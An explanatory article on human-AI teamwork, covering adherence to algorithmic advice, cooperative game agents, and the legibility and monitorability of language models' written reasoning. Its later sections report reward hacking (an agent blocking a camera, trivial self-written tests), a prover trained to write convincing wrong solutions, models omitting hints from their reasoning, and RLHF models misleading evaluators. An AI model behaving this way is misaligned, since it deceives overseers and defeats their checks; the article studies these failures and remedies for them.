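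In practice the reasons overlap. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, citing Business Insider, describes managers who repeatedly overrode new software for assigning staff. They distrusted it, which is aversion. They also thought warehouse conditions changed too quickly for it, which might be private information, and worried that it would leave their own areas short of people, which looks like a conflict between each manager's targets and those of the whole warehouse.

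### Advice for the people who will take it

The adherence level θ does not distinguish between lapses. McLaughlin and Spiess instead consider whether the person would follow the advice in each case. In their hiring example, the software can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it or give no recommendation. The manager would decide whether or not to hire the applicant in each of these three situations, so there are eight possible patterns of response.

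They rule out the four patterns in which a recommendation would push the manager toward the opposite decision. In the remaining patterns, the manager either ignores the software or complies with it. To predict the decision on each applicant, it is then enough to know whether the manager would comply and what the manager would decide without a recommendation. Advice that the manager will ignore has no effect, so if the software doesn't otherwise change how people decide, the designer should fit the software to the cases in which people comply.

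In the hiring game, participants hired most engineers whatever the software recommended, so advice from a rule fitted to the other applicants worked better than advice from the best standalone rule. A single adherence level can't explain this result. Each applicant was a separate decision, so if participants had ignored the advice at random, the best standalone rule would also have given the best advice.

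The experiment also included people with no software, and two versions that gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types.

| Software | Correct decisions | Departures from advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best standalone rule | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Standalone rule, no advice on two types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Rule fitted to applicants other than engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
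| Fitted rule, no advice on two types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

With the last of these, a perfectly rational person would have made one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants made about five, and did no better than with the simpler fitted rule. McLaughlin and Spiess attribute this to noisy decisions and the difficulty of more complex advice. Of the 961 participants who had software, 376 misunderstood something about how it worked, and the benefits of the better rules were clearer among those who did not.

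An employer rarely knows in advance which people will follow which recommendations. For cases where the only data are decisions people made without software, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest assuming that people are more likely to follow advice when they would otherwise have made a mistake. The software should then learn where people go wrong and recommend the alternative in those cases. The assumption has some support, since Berger and colleagues found that people took contrary advice more often when they had been wrong than when they had been right. It will fail where people most resist advice about their worst decisions.

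### Should people simply follow the advice more often?

Weakening good advice because people don't follow it may seem like the wrong solution, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model partly supports this objection. They prove that if the designer adapts the advice to the adherence level, higher adherence never lowers the return. In their model, persuading people to comply is therefore always worthwhile if it costs nothing.

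The result does not hold for advice that stays fixed. In the five-state example with the original plan, raising adherence from 10% to 40% lowers the return from 0.415 to 0.28, because the person starts the plan more often but still rarely completes it. Training that raises adherence only partway could therefore make outcomes worse.

It also matters which recommendations people follow. Someone who follows half of the corrected plan's recommendations gets a return of 0.40. Raising adherence to 90% everywhere lifts the return to 0.50, which only matches old practice. If the person still goes to state 2 only half the time but learns always to continue from there to state 4, the return is 0.525. A hospital that introduces a new treatment may gain more by teaching doctors how to manage patients already on it than by urging them to follow the software in general.

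Raising adherence is the right aim when people know nothing relevant that the algorithm lacks and deviate to avoid effort or out of distrust, but not when their deviations carry information, as they did in the hiring game.

Overrides also protect against faults in the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe automatic pricing programs that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01. The £0.01 listings cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who followed every recommendation would have approved those prices.

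A company can also raise adherence selectively. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries at the fashion retailer Zalando, where staff can propose changes to the algorithm's prices. The experiment blocked proposals only from the group that a predictive score had marked as likely to do worse than the rest, and this improved results on average. Such a filter lets the company keep using most of what its staff know, provided the score can recognise bad overrides. The score may be worst at recognising them for new products, where the merchants' experience suggests that human knowledge is most valuable.

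Sometimes high adherence is not achievable. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization estimate that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. For a patient who is likely to miss doses, a slightly less effective drug that still works when doses are missed may be a better prescription than the drug that performed best in trials.

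## Why do near-perfect game players make poor partners?

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against copies of itself, and became stronger than any human without training against one. This kind of training works much less well when the program has to cooperate with someone it hasn't trained with. Games are useful for studying this problem because researchers can measure both how well a program plays alone and how well it and a weaker player do as a team.

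### Opponents and partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If a program plays its equilibrium strategy, an opponent can't gain by playing something else, so the program is guaranteed at least its equilibrium result against anyone, including people who make strange mistakes.

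An opponent's mistakes can't hurt a program that plays its equilibrium strategy in a competitive game, but a partner's mistakes can hurt it in a cooperative game, where both players receive the same payoff. A partner who departs from the equilibrium can't raise that payoff and may lower it a lot. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each game. In the competitive game, the program picks the option that guarantees 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the option that should earn 8, and gets 1 when the partner blunders.

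Cooperation can also fail when nobody blunders. Suppose two cooks carry food around a central counter. They earn 1 point if they go the same way round and nothing if they collide.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Program goes clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Program goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

Either direction works perfectly if both partners choose it, and a program trained with a copy of itself will settle on one of them. If 70% of people go clockwise, a clockwise program averages 0.7 with people and an anticlockwise one 0.3, although each scores 1 with a copy of itself. A program that tosses a coin is safe, because it averages 0.5 with any partner, but that is only half of the best result.

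More training of the same kind doesn't help. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in a zero-sum game, each copy of the agent earns points by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so both keep meeting new situations to learn from. In a cooperative game, once two copies have a convention that works, neither has a reason to try another.

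### Chess with a weak partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess programs that are worse players than a leading engine but better partners. In their experiments each colour belongs to a team of one strong and one weak player, who share the moves in one of two ways:

- In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it. They can't consult, whereas in early Advanced Chess, according to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), engines did the calculating and people contributed strategy.
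- In hand and brain, a popular chess variant, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it.

The weak partner was Maia, a program trained on millions of online games to imitate human players of a given level. Most tests used the version that imitates players rated 1100, about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess. The usual strong partner was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, which played at about 3050.

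Leela chooses moves that a strong player can follow up. Hamade and colleagues replaced it with three agents that allow for Maia:

- The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it mostly examines continuations that a weak player would choose.
- The expector considers every combination of who might make the next two moves, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
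- The attuned agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Suppose, ignoring the opponents' reply, that one move gives the team a 70% chance of winning if the strong partner plays next and a 40% chance if Maia does, while another move gives 62% and 58%. Leela would prefer the first move. The expector would choose the second, because its average is 60%, compared with 55% for the first.

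Each agent teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The score is the share of games won, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% would mean the agent was as good a partner as Leela.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
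| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents were better partners than Leela but lost heavily to it when playing alone. (The hand-and-brain expector only names pieces, so it can't play alone.) In the tag-team format, replacing Leela with the expector raised joint performance by 16.5 points but lowered standalone performance by 36.

The results against Leela alone rule out the explanation that the new agents are simply stronger players. The last row shows that being closer to Maia's level is not enough to make a partner better than Leela, since a second Maia did terribly as the strong partner. Avoiding disagreement is not enough either. In hand and brain, Hamade and colleagues also let Maia choose every move freely, which removes all disagreement between the partners, and it scored 40%.

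An agent can give up less of its solo strength, but it then helps less as a partner. Hamade and colleagues trained another attuned agent on more games but only on Leela's moves, not Maia's. It scored 36.5% alone against Leela, up from the original agent's 12.5%, but 52% as a tag-team partner, down from the original's 55%.

### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

An agent can score well in these games without helping its partner, because it can also exploit the weak player on the other team. To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team format, the expector's own moves lost 1.37 percentage points on average, slightly more than the opposing Leela's 1.16. But its Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, less than the opposing Maia's 4.21.

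The expector tricked the opposing Maia, which lost 1.38 points more when it moved right after the expector than when it moved after the expector's partner. It also helped its own Maia, whose next move lost 1.88 points less if the expector had made the team's previous move and the opposing Leela had replied. The tree agent had smaller effects of both kinds. The attuned agent did some tricking but gave its partner no clear immediate help. These two agents also influenced the weak players over longer stretches of the game, by steering towards different kinds of position.

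A simplified expector designed only to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, and one designed only to help its own Maia scored 57%. Few jobs involve a weak opponent to trick, so 57% is probably the better guide to how much a partner designed to help would add outside chess.

In hand and brain, the tree agent was the best agent, but Maia's moves were slightly worse when it named the piece than when Maia chose freely. The agent seems to have won by creating difficult positions for the other team. When it made Maia switch to a different piece, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 after a similar correction by Leela. Only the expector improved its partner's moves, by 0.3 points on average.

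### When the partner is not the expected one

The chess agents can do worse with a partner they weren't designed for. An expector designed for the 1100-rated Maia scored 66.5% with it, but 53% with a Maia that imitates players rated 1900. The tree agent's score fell from 56.5% to 41.5%, worse than Leela. Agents designed for the stronger Maia still beat Leela with the weaker one in every test. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents designed for a weak player gamble on mistakes that better players don't make.

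The expector was also tested with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, whose moves it predicted using the general Maia nearest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly better than Leela with 18 of the 23. However, it scored only 44% with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which is about as strong as the 1100-rated Maia but plays in a different style. The agent therefore has to predict reasonably well which mistakes its partner will make, not just allow for weakness in general.

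Every player in these experiments was a program. Maia imitates human moves, but it doesn't learn its partner's habits, lose patience or stop trying, as a person might. Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) studied when real players switched roles in a hand-and-brain team with Maia, but it did not test skill-compatible agents.

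### Cooking with strangers

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested the problem on people with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers trained some agents only with other agents. They trained another agent with a model of a human player, a network that had learned to imitate people from recordings of about 16 games between people in each kitchen.

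Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than both types trained among machines, and in the other two it scored about the same as the better of them. It was significantly better overall, but its lead was smaller than with simulated partners, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

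Those habits could be very rigid. In one kitchen, the agent trained with itself used only one of the two pots, and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained among machines acted as if everyone would go round in a particular direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Later work suggests that many of these failures happen because the agents reach situations they didn't meet in training, which is a simpler cause than the clashing conventions in the two-by-two table. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) collected situations that arise when separately trained agents play together, and started training games from them. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the agents had no chance to agree on conventions with each other. In the most complicated kitchen, agents' scores with unfamiliar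 partners rose from 59 to 140, while their scores with a copy of themselves rose from 163 to 184.

This closed between 40% and 87% of the gap in the three kitchens where unfamiliar partners had been a problem. Many agents had failed simply because a partner led them into situations they had never practised. In Overcooked both cooks see everything, so a well-practised agent can notice which way its partner is going and follow.

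### Hints that only a copy understands

Conventions matter more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a perfect score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn they play a card, discard one or give a limited hint, such as pointing out all the red cards in a partner's hand. Since hints are scarce, players read extra meaning into them, and programs trained together develop their own conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

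Agents that train together can develop arbitrary codes that nobody outside the training run knows. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), separately trained agents scored barely above zero when paired. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a method that tries to prevent such codes by requiring an agent to treat interchangeable things, such as the five colours, in the same way, so "red" can't acquire a special meaning. In a small test, an agent trained this way averaged 15.8 points with people, while an agent without this training averaged 9.2. Both scored about 24 with copies of themselves.

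In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) then asked whether people liked playing with Other-Play. Each of 29 participants played three games with it and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on human conventions. Participants did not know which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot on every question except mental workload. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 over three with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. Another said of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

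Experienced players disliked Other-Play most, while novices rated the two programs about equally. The difference disappeared in a larger study with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). If that study included more novices, this may be why. It also confirmed that scores are a poor guide to preferences. When a program that moved at random was left out, the game score explained only about 4% of the variation in how people rated their partner's teamwork.

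Obvious blunders seem to matter more. Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable. Of the presses made after the program played a card, 43% were for a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable.

In the 2025 study, people also gave some of their highest ratings to learning programs trained by off-belief learning, which builds conventions up in levels. A level-1 agent treats hints only as facts about the cards. A level-2 agent plays as if its partner were level 1, and so on, so the conventions come from the rules instead of accidents in training. Level-1 agents averaged 21.3 points when paired with a copy of themselves, and level-4 agents averaged 24.2. Playing without conventions therefore lowers the score by about three points, but agents can regain nearly all of them with conventions that outsiders can follow.

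### What the remedies cost

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared the main remedies in two-player Hanabi. The agents being tested could learn from at most 1,858 human games, and their partners were programs trained on 101,096 games between people.

| Training method | Human games used | Average score with human-like partners |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 |
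| Practising with a human model | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Practising with varied partners | None | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 |
| Self-play kept close to human play | 1,858 | 12.8 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.1 |

Practising with a human model works if the model is good. An agent whose human model had learned from all the games scored 22.6. With a poor model, the agent learns to work with a partner who doesn't behave like a real person. In Overcooked, its results were weakest in the two kitchens where the human model was worst. Practising with a human model can also make an agent a much weaker player. The attuned chess agent, which was trained this way, lost most of its ability to compete with Leela.

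To stay close to human play, an agent starts by imitating people and then improves through self-play, while training penalises it for drifting away from them. It minimises

(1 − λ) · (ordinary self-play loss) + λ · (distance from the human model)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strictly it has to resemble people. Dizdarević and colleagues made their test partners in this way from the full set of games. These averaged 22.6 and 23.0 with a copy, about two points below the best Hanabi programs. They still predicted 63% of the moves people made, compared with 66% and 71% for pure imitations, and almost never lost a game outright, as the imitations often did. With only 1,858 human games, however, the method did little better than ordinary self-play.

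Practising with varied partners needs no human data, but it takes a lot of computing. The agent in the table trained with 144 versions of 36 other agents. In the 2025 study of preferences, an agent trained by a related method scored 23.1 with a copy of itself, about a point less than the best off-belief agent. Variety helps only if it includes the ways people differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who prefers to make tomato soup. An agent whose training partners varied but all sought a high score kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports more success with an agent trained on deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, people scored higher with it than with an expert human partner.

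Recent methods try to make agents more adaptable. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that infers its partner's strategy during the game achieved higher team scores with 119 people than two agents trained with varied partners. The study also slowed all the agents to human speed, which gives up some of their strength. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that training with varied partners often fails to prepare agents for unfamiliar ones. They instead block off some situations during training so that the agent has to cope with many kinds of imperfect partner, and found that this also worked well with people. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourage agents to attend to the same prominent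 objects as their partners, so that they can coordinate on something other than a private code.

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner, an experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019. Their agent practised only with itself, but in an enormous number of randomly generated kitchens. Eighty people then played with it in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than an agent trained in those two kitchens with varied partners, but lower than the best specialist trained there. However, that specialist scored nothing when paired with unfamiliar agents in 100 new kitchens.

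People nevertheless preferred the generalist to the specialist. They found it less frustrating and better at adapting to them, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues think its adaptability partly explains its lower score, because an agent that goes along with its partner's plan will do so even when the plan is bad.

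## What does it cost to keep an AI system's work checkable by people?

Hanabi programs that train only with copies of themselves develop codes that outsiders can't read, because only the score matters in training. Something similar can happen to language models. Before answering a hard question, many of them write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers often improve it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A common reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question x with correct answer y, the model's expected reward is then

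Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every reasoning text z that the model might write. The text affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, so a baffling explanation earns as much as a clear one if both end in the right number.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example of the style that can develop, from Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Worse cases are unreadable. A person who can't follow the work can still accept or reject the answer, but can't find a faulty step and correct it.

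### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to grade-school maths questions. Its solutions grew longer and worked through each question in several ways. They eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was right. Half the solutions were wrong, and the participants weren't told how well they were doing. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on a less trained model's.

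The proposed remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds and learns to tell them apart.
2. The prover solves new problems in one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the misleading role, which the researchers call "sneaky", it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
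3. The new solutions join the verifier's study material. Both models return to their original state, and the next round begins.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the misleading prover worked out Shawna's age correctly and then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3 it used a subtler error, multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three and then doing every later calculation correctly.

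The helpful prover became more accurate and easier to check. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model. But its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone, which implies that the model started at about 40%.

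A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to unstable training and garbled solutions, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

### Was the tax worth paying?

A wrong answer does harm only if the checker misses it. The share of all answers that are wrong and get through is

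(1 − S) · m

where S is the model's standalone accuracy and m is the chance that the checker misses an error. Suppose people misjudge 30% of the solutions from the model trained only for correctness and 15% of the helpful prover's, whether the solution is right or wrong. Out of 100 problems:

| | Trained for correctness only | Helpful prover | As accurate as the first, as legible as the second |
|---|---|---|---|
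| Correct solutions | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 56 | 51 | 68 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Solutions rejected | 38 | 43 | 29 |

The helpful prover makes twice as many errors as the less legible model, but people miss half as large a share of them, so the same number go unnoticed with either model. The helpful prover also gives fewer correct answers, so on these assumptions the less legible model is the better partner.

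But the example probably makes that model look better than it is. Kirchner and colleagues found that its solutions were hardest to judge on problems it often got wrong, which is where checking matters most. They also point out that they could have stopped its training earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible. So the 20-point gap may overstate how much accuracy must be given up for legibility.

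These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 and the problems were easy. The method also needs problems with known answers, which people lack when they most need to check a model's work.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

The last column of the table is the obvious target, and Kirchner and colleagues suggested reaching it with two models. One solves the problem in whatever way works best, and the other turns the result into something a person can check. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correct answers, left it unchanged, and then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same answer. As in the original game, a misleading version of the translator was trained to make wrong answers convincing.

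| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The method still needs extra computing for a second model. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the benefit is less certain than the drawbacks. They also suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution.

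A translation gives an argument for the solver's answer, which need not match how the solver reached it. That is enough for a maths problem, where a valid argument proves the answer whoever wrote it. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why a model recommended a particular drug, and whether the patient's allergy affected the recommendation.

### How readable is written reasoning now?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scored the written reasoning of five reasoning models on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). The results seemed reassuring, with legibility ranging from 97.3% to 99.9% and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. However, an AI judge assigned the scores, and only for questions that the models had answered correctly.

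In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether it helped them reach the correct answer. Across 12 models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning, more accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39.

The tendency has clear exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and was the most helpful model. But the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness, although Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7% for legibility. Its sentences may be clear but skip steps that a weaker reader needs. The readers here were small language models, so people might rank the 12 differently.

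Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. According to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra solves some tasks with less written work. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study that found the same trend across models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study attributed the trend partly to the models' greater ability, and also to their design, their training and the wish to save computing power.

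A model's written reasoning can be readable and still omit something that influenced its answer. NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users* reports an Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints to models. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, possibly because they could use the hint without writing anything down. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found similar omissions, on harmless tasks, when the model did need its written reasoning to succeed.

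### Does readable reasoning make models worse?

Sullivan and Koller prove that, in a sense, keeping an AI system's work checkable by people must mean giving up some performance. They measure how far a model's output has drifted from what people would write, and show that loosening any limit on this drift allows a higher expected reward.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the measure covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly and 40% give a particular wrong answer. As a model becomes certain of the correct answer, its measured drift grows without limit, even if its reasoning still reads exactly like a person's. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model writes the reasoning that leads people astray and then gives the right answer, the words must have changed their meaning.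 This is a fair point about problems that people can't solve, but neither it nor the theorem shows how much accuracy a model would lose by explaining itself clearly, and their experiments did not test this.

The experiments did test when drift occurs. The researchers trained three small models on school maths, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the final answer. For two of the three models, reasoning was harder to follow after training by reward. The third, Qwen, showed no real difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning something new. Consistent with this, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on correct answers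 can even make reasoning easier to monitor, but much less so when the problems are hard.

In the two models that drifted, the more readable version was also more accurate, scoring 32% against 23% for Llama and 24% against 12% for Gemma. So readability need not lower accuracy if the model has good worked solutions to imitate. Such solutions are rarely available for problems at the edge of what anyone can solve. In the best-known case of a real loss, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance.

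### The price in computing

Long reasoning uses a lot of compute, so developers train models to keep it short. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and had an AI judge rate its legibility and coverage. On graduate-level science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4.

They then retrained the model to make its reasoning more informative. For each question, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. A piece earns a reward if it makes its own answer much more likely than the other pieces make that answer. Training focuses on the least informative pieces, and a penalty discourages the model from giving words a new, private meaning.

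| Test | Lost score regained | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition maths | 23.6% | 72.5% |

In the science test, adding back about a fifth of the length saved therefore restored more than half of what readers had lost. Accuracy on the other two tests stayed the same or improved. Legibility required a longer text here, but it did not reduce the number of correct answers. The judge's scores for coverage also rose, so the model must have written down more of the steps rather than only stating its answer early, which could in principle have been enough to earn this reward.

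Developers can also make a system's work easier to check by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length, but this takes more computing. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger one with short reasoning. The extra computing adds up for a company that answers millions of questions.

### Approving each step in advance

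A person checking a finished solution can at least read all of it before using it. An agent that acts over many steps is harder to check, because it may reach a high score through a plan that no one would have approved. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a way to rule out such plans even if nobody can recognise them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each step with everything that follows from it:

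r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ is the next one, and so on, and γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces all the later terms with an overseer's judgement:

r₁ + a₁

Here a₁ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps that seem sensible to the overseer beforehand.

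One of the tests is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, which lets it score with both.

If the honest route takes 10 steps and the dishonest one 30, the honest route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the dishonest one 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so ordinary training favours cheating. Under MONA, the overseer forecasts the score for someone who means to deliver a single box. A step towards the hole leaves nine to go, so the forecast is 0.91 and the step earns −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. A step towards the camera leaves eleven to go, so the forecast is 0.89 and the step earns −0.01 + 0.89 = 0.88. The agent gets no credit for the second box when it steps towards the camera,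 so it heads for the hole.

In the experiment, the agent trained with MONA did not block the camera, while agents trained to look far enough ahead did. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed to look a few steps ahead to do the job well, but it could still do so without cheating.

### Which good strategies are lost?

MONA discards any plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, even if the plan is brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game how good it was. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

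In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the score is only a rough guide to what people want, a system that scores lower can serve them better. In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial test cases that almost any program would pass. It earned a higher training reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on proper tests that it had not written.

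How much performance is lost also depends on the overseer's standard for approving a step. A strict overseer approves a step only if they could complete the plan themselves. This excludes most superhuman strategies, but it lets a person take over halfway, which the optimal plans in the study of partial adherence did not allow. A more lenient overseer assumes that the agent will finish the job and asks only whether the step looks useful. This allows strategies that the overseer would never have thought of, because evaluating a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the lenient standard to be the right choice in many cases.

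MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct in other ways. They saw it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. MONA can't prevent a bad step that looks good to the overseer.

### Can clear work mislead?

Supporters of legibility argue that it is worth some loss of performance while models still make mistakes that people have to catch. NDTV reports that 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere jointly urged developers to study models' written reasoning and monitor it while it remains visible. In the table of 100 maths problems, if people misjudged only 10% of the helpful prover's solutions instead of 15%, they would accept 54 correct answers and four wrong ones, compared with 56 correct and six wrong from the less legible model. Avoiding two wrong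 answers is worth losing two correct ones in medicine, but perhaps not in a homework app.

Critics can reply that clear work may make people more confident without making them better at catching its errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) supports them. Models trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. When the researchers then rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On question answering, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". Approval was therefore a poor measure of correctness under both kinds of training.

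Kirchner and colleagues found the same weakness in machine judges. When provers earned rewards only for convincing the verifier, the provers' accuracy eventually fell below 20%, although larger verifiers learned to resist after a few rounds. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks carries a similar risk. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. Redwood Research considers the reasoning less trustworthy because the model may have learned to write reasoning that scores well.

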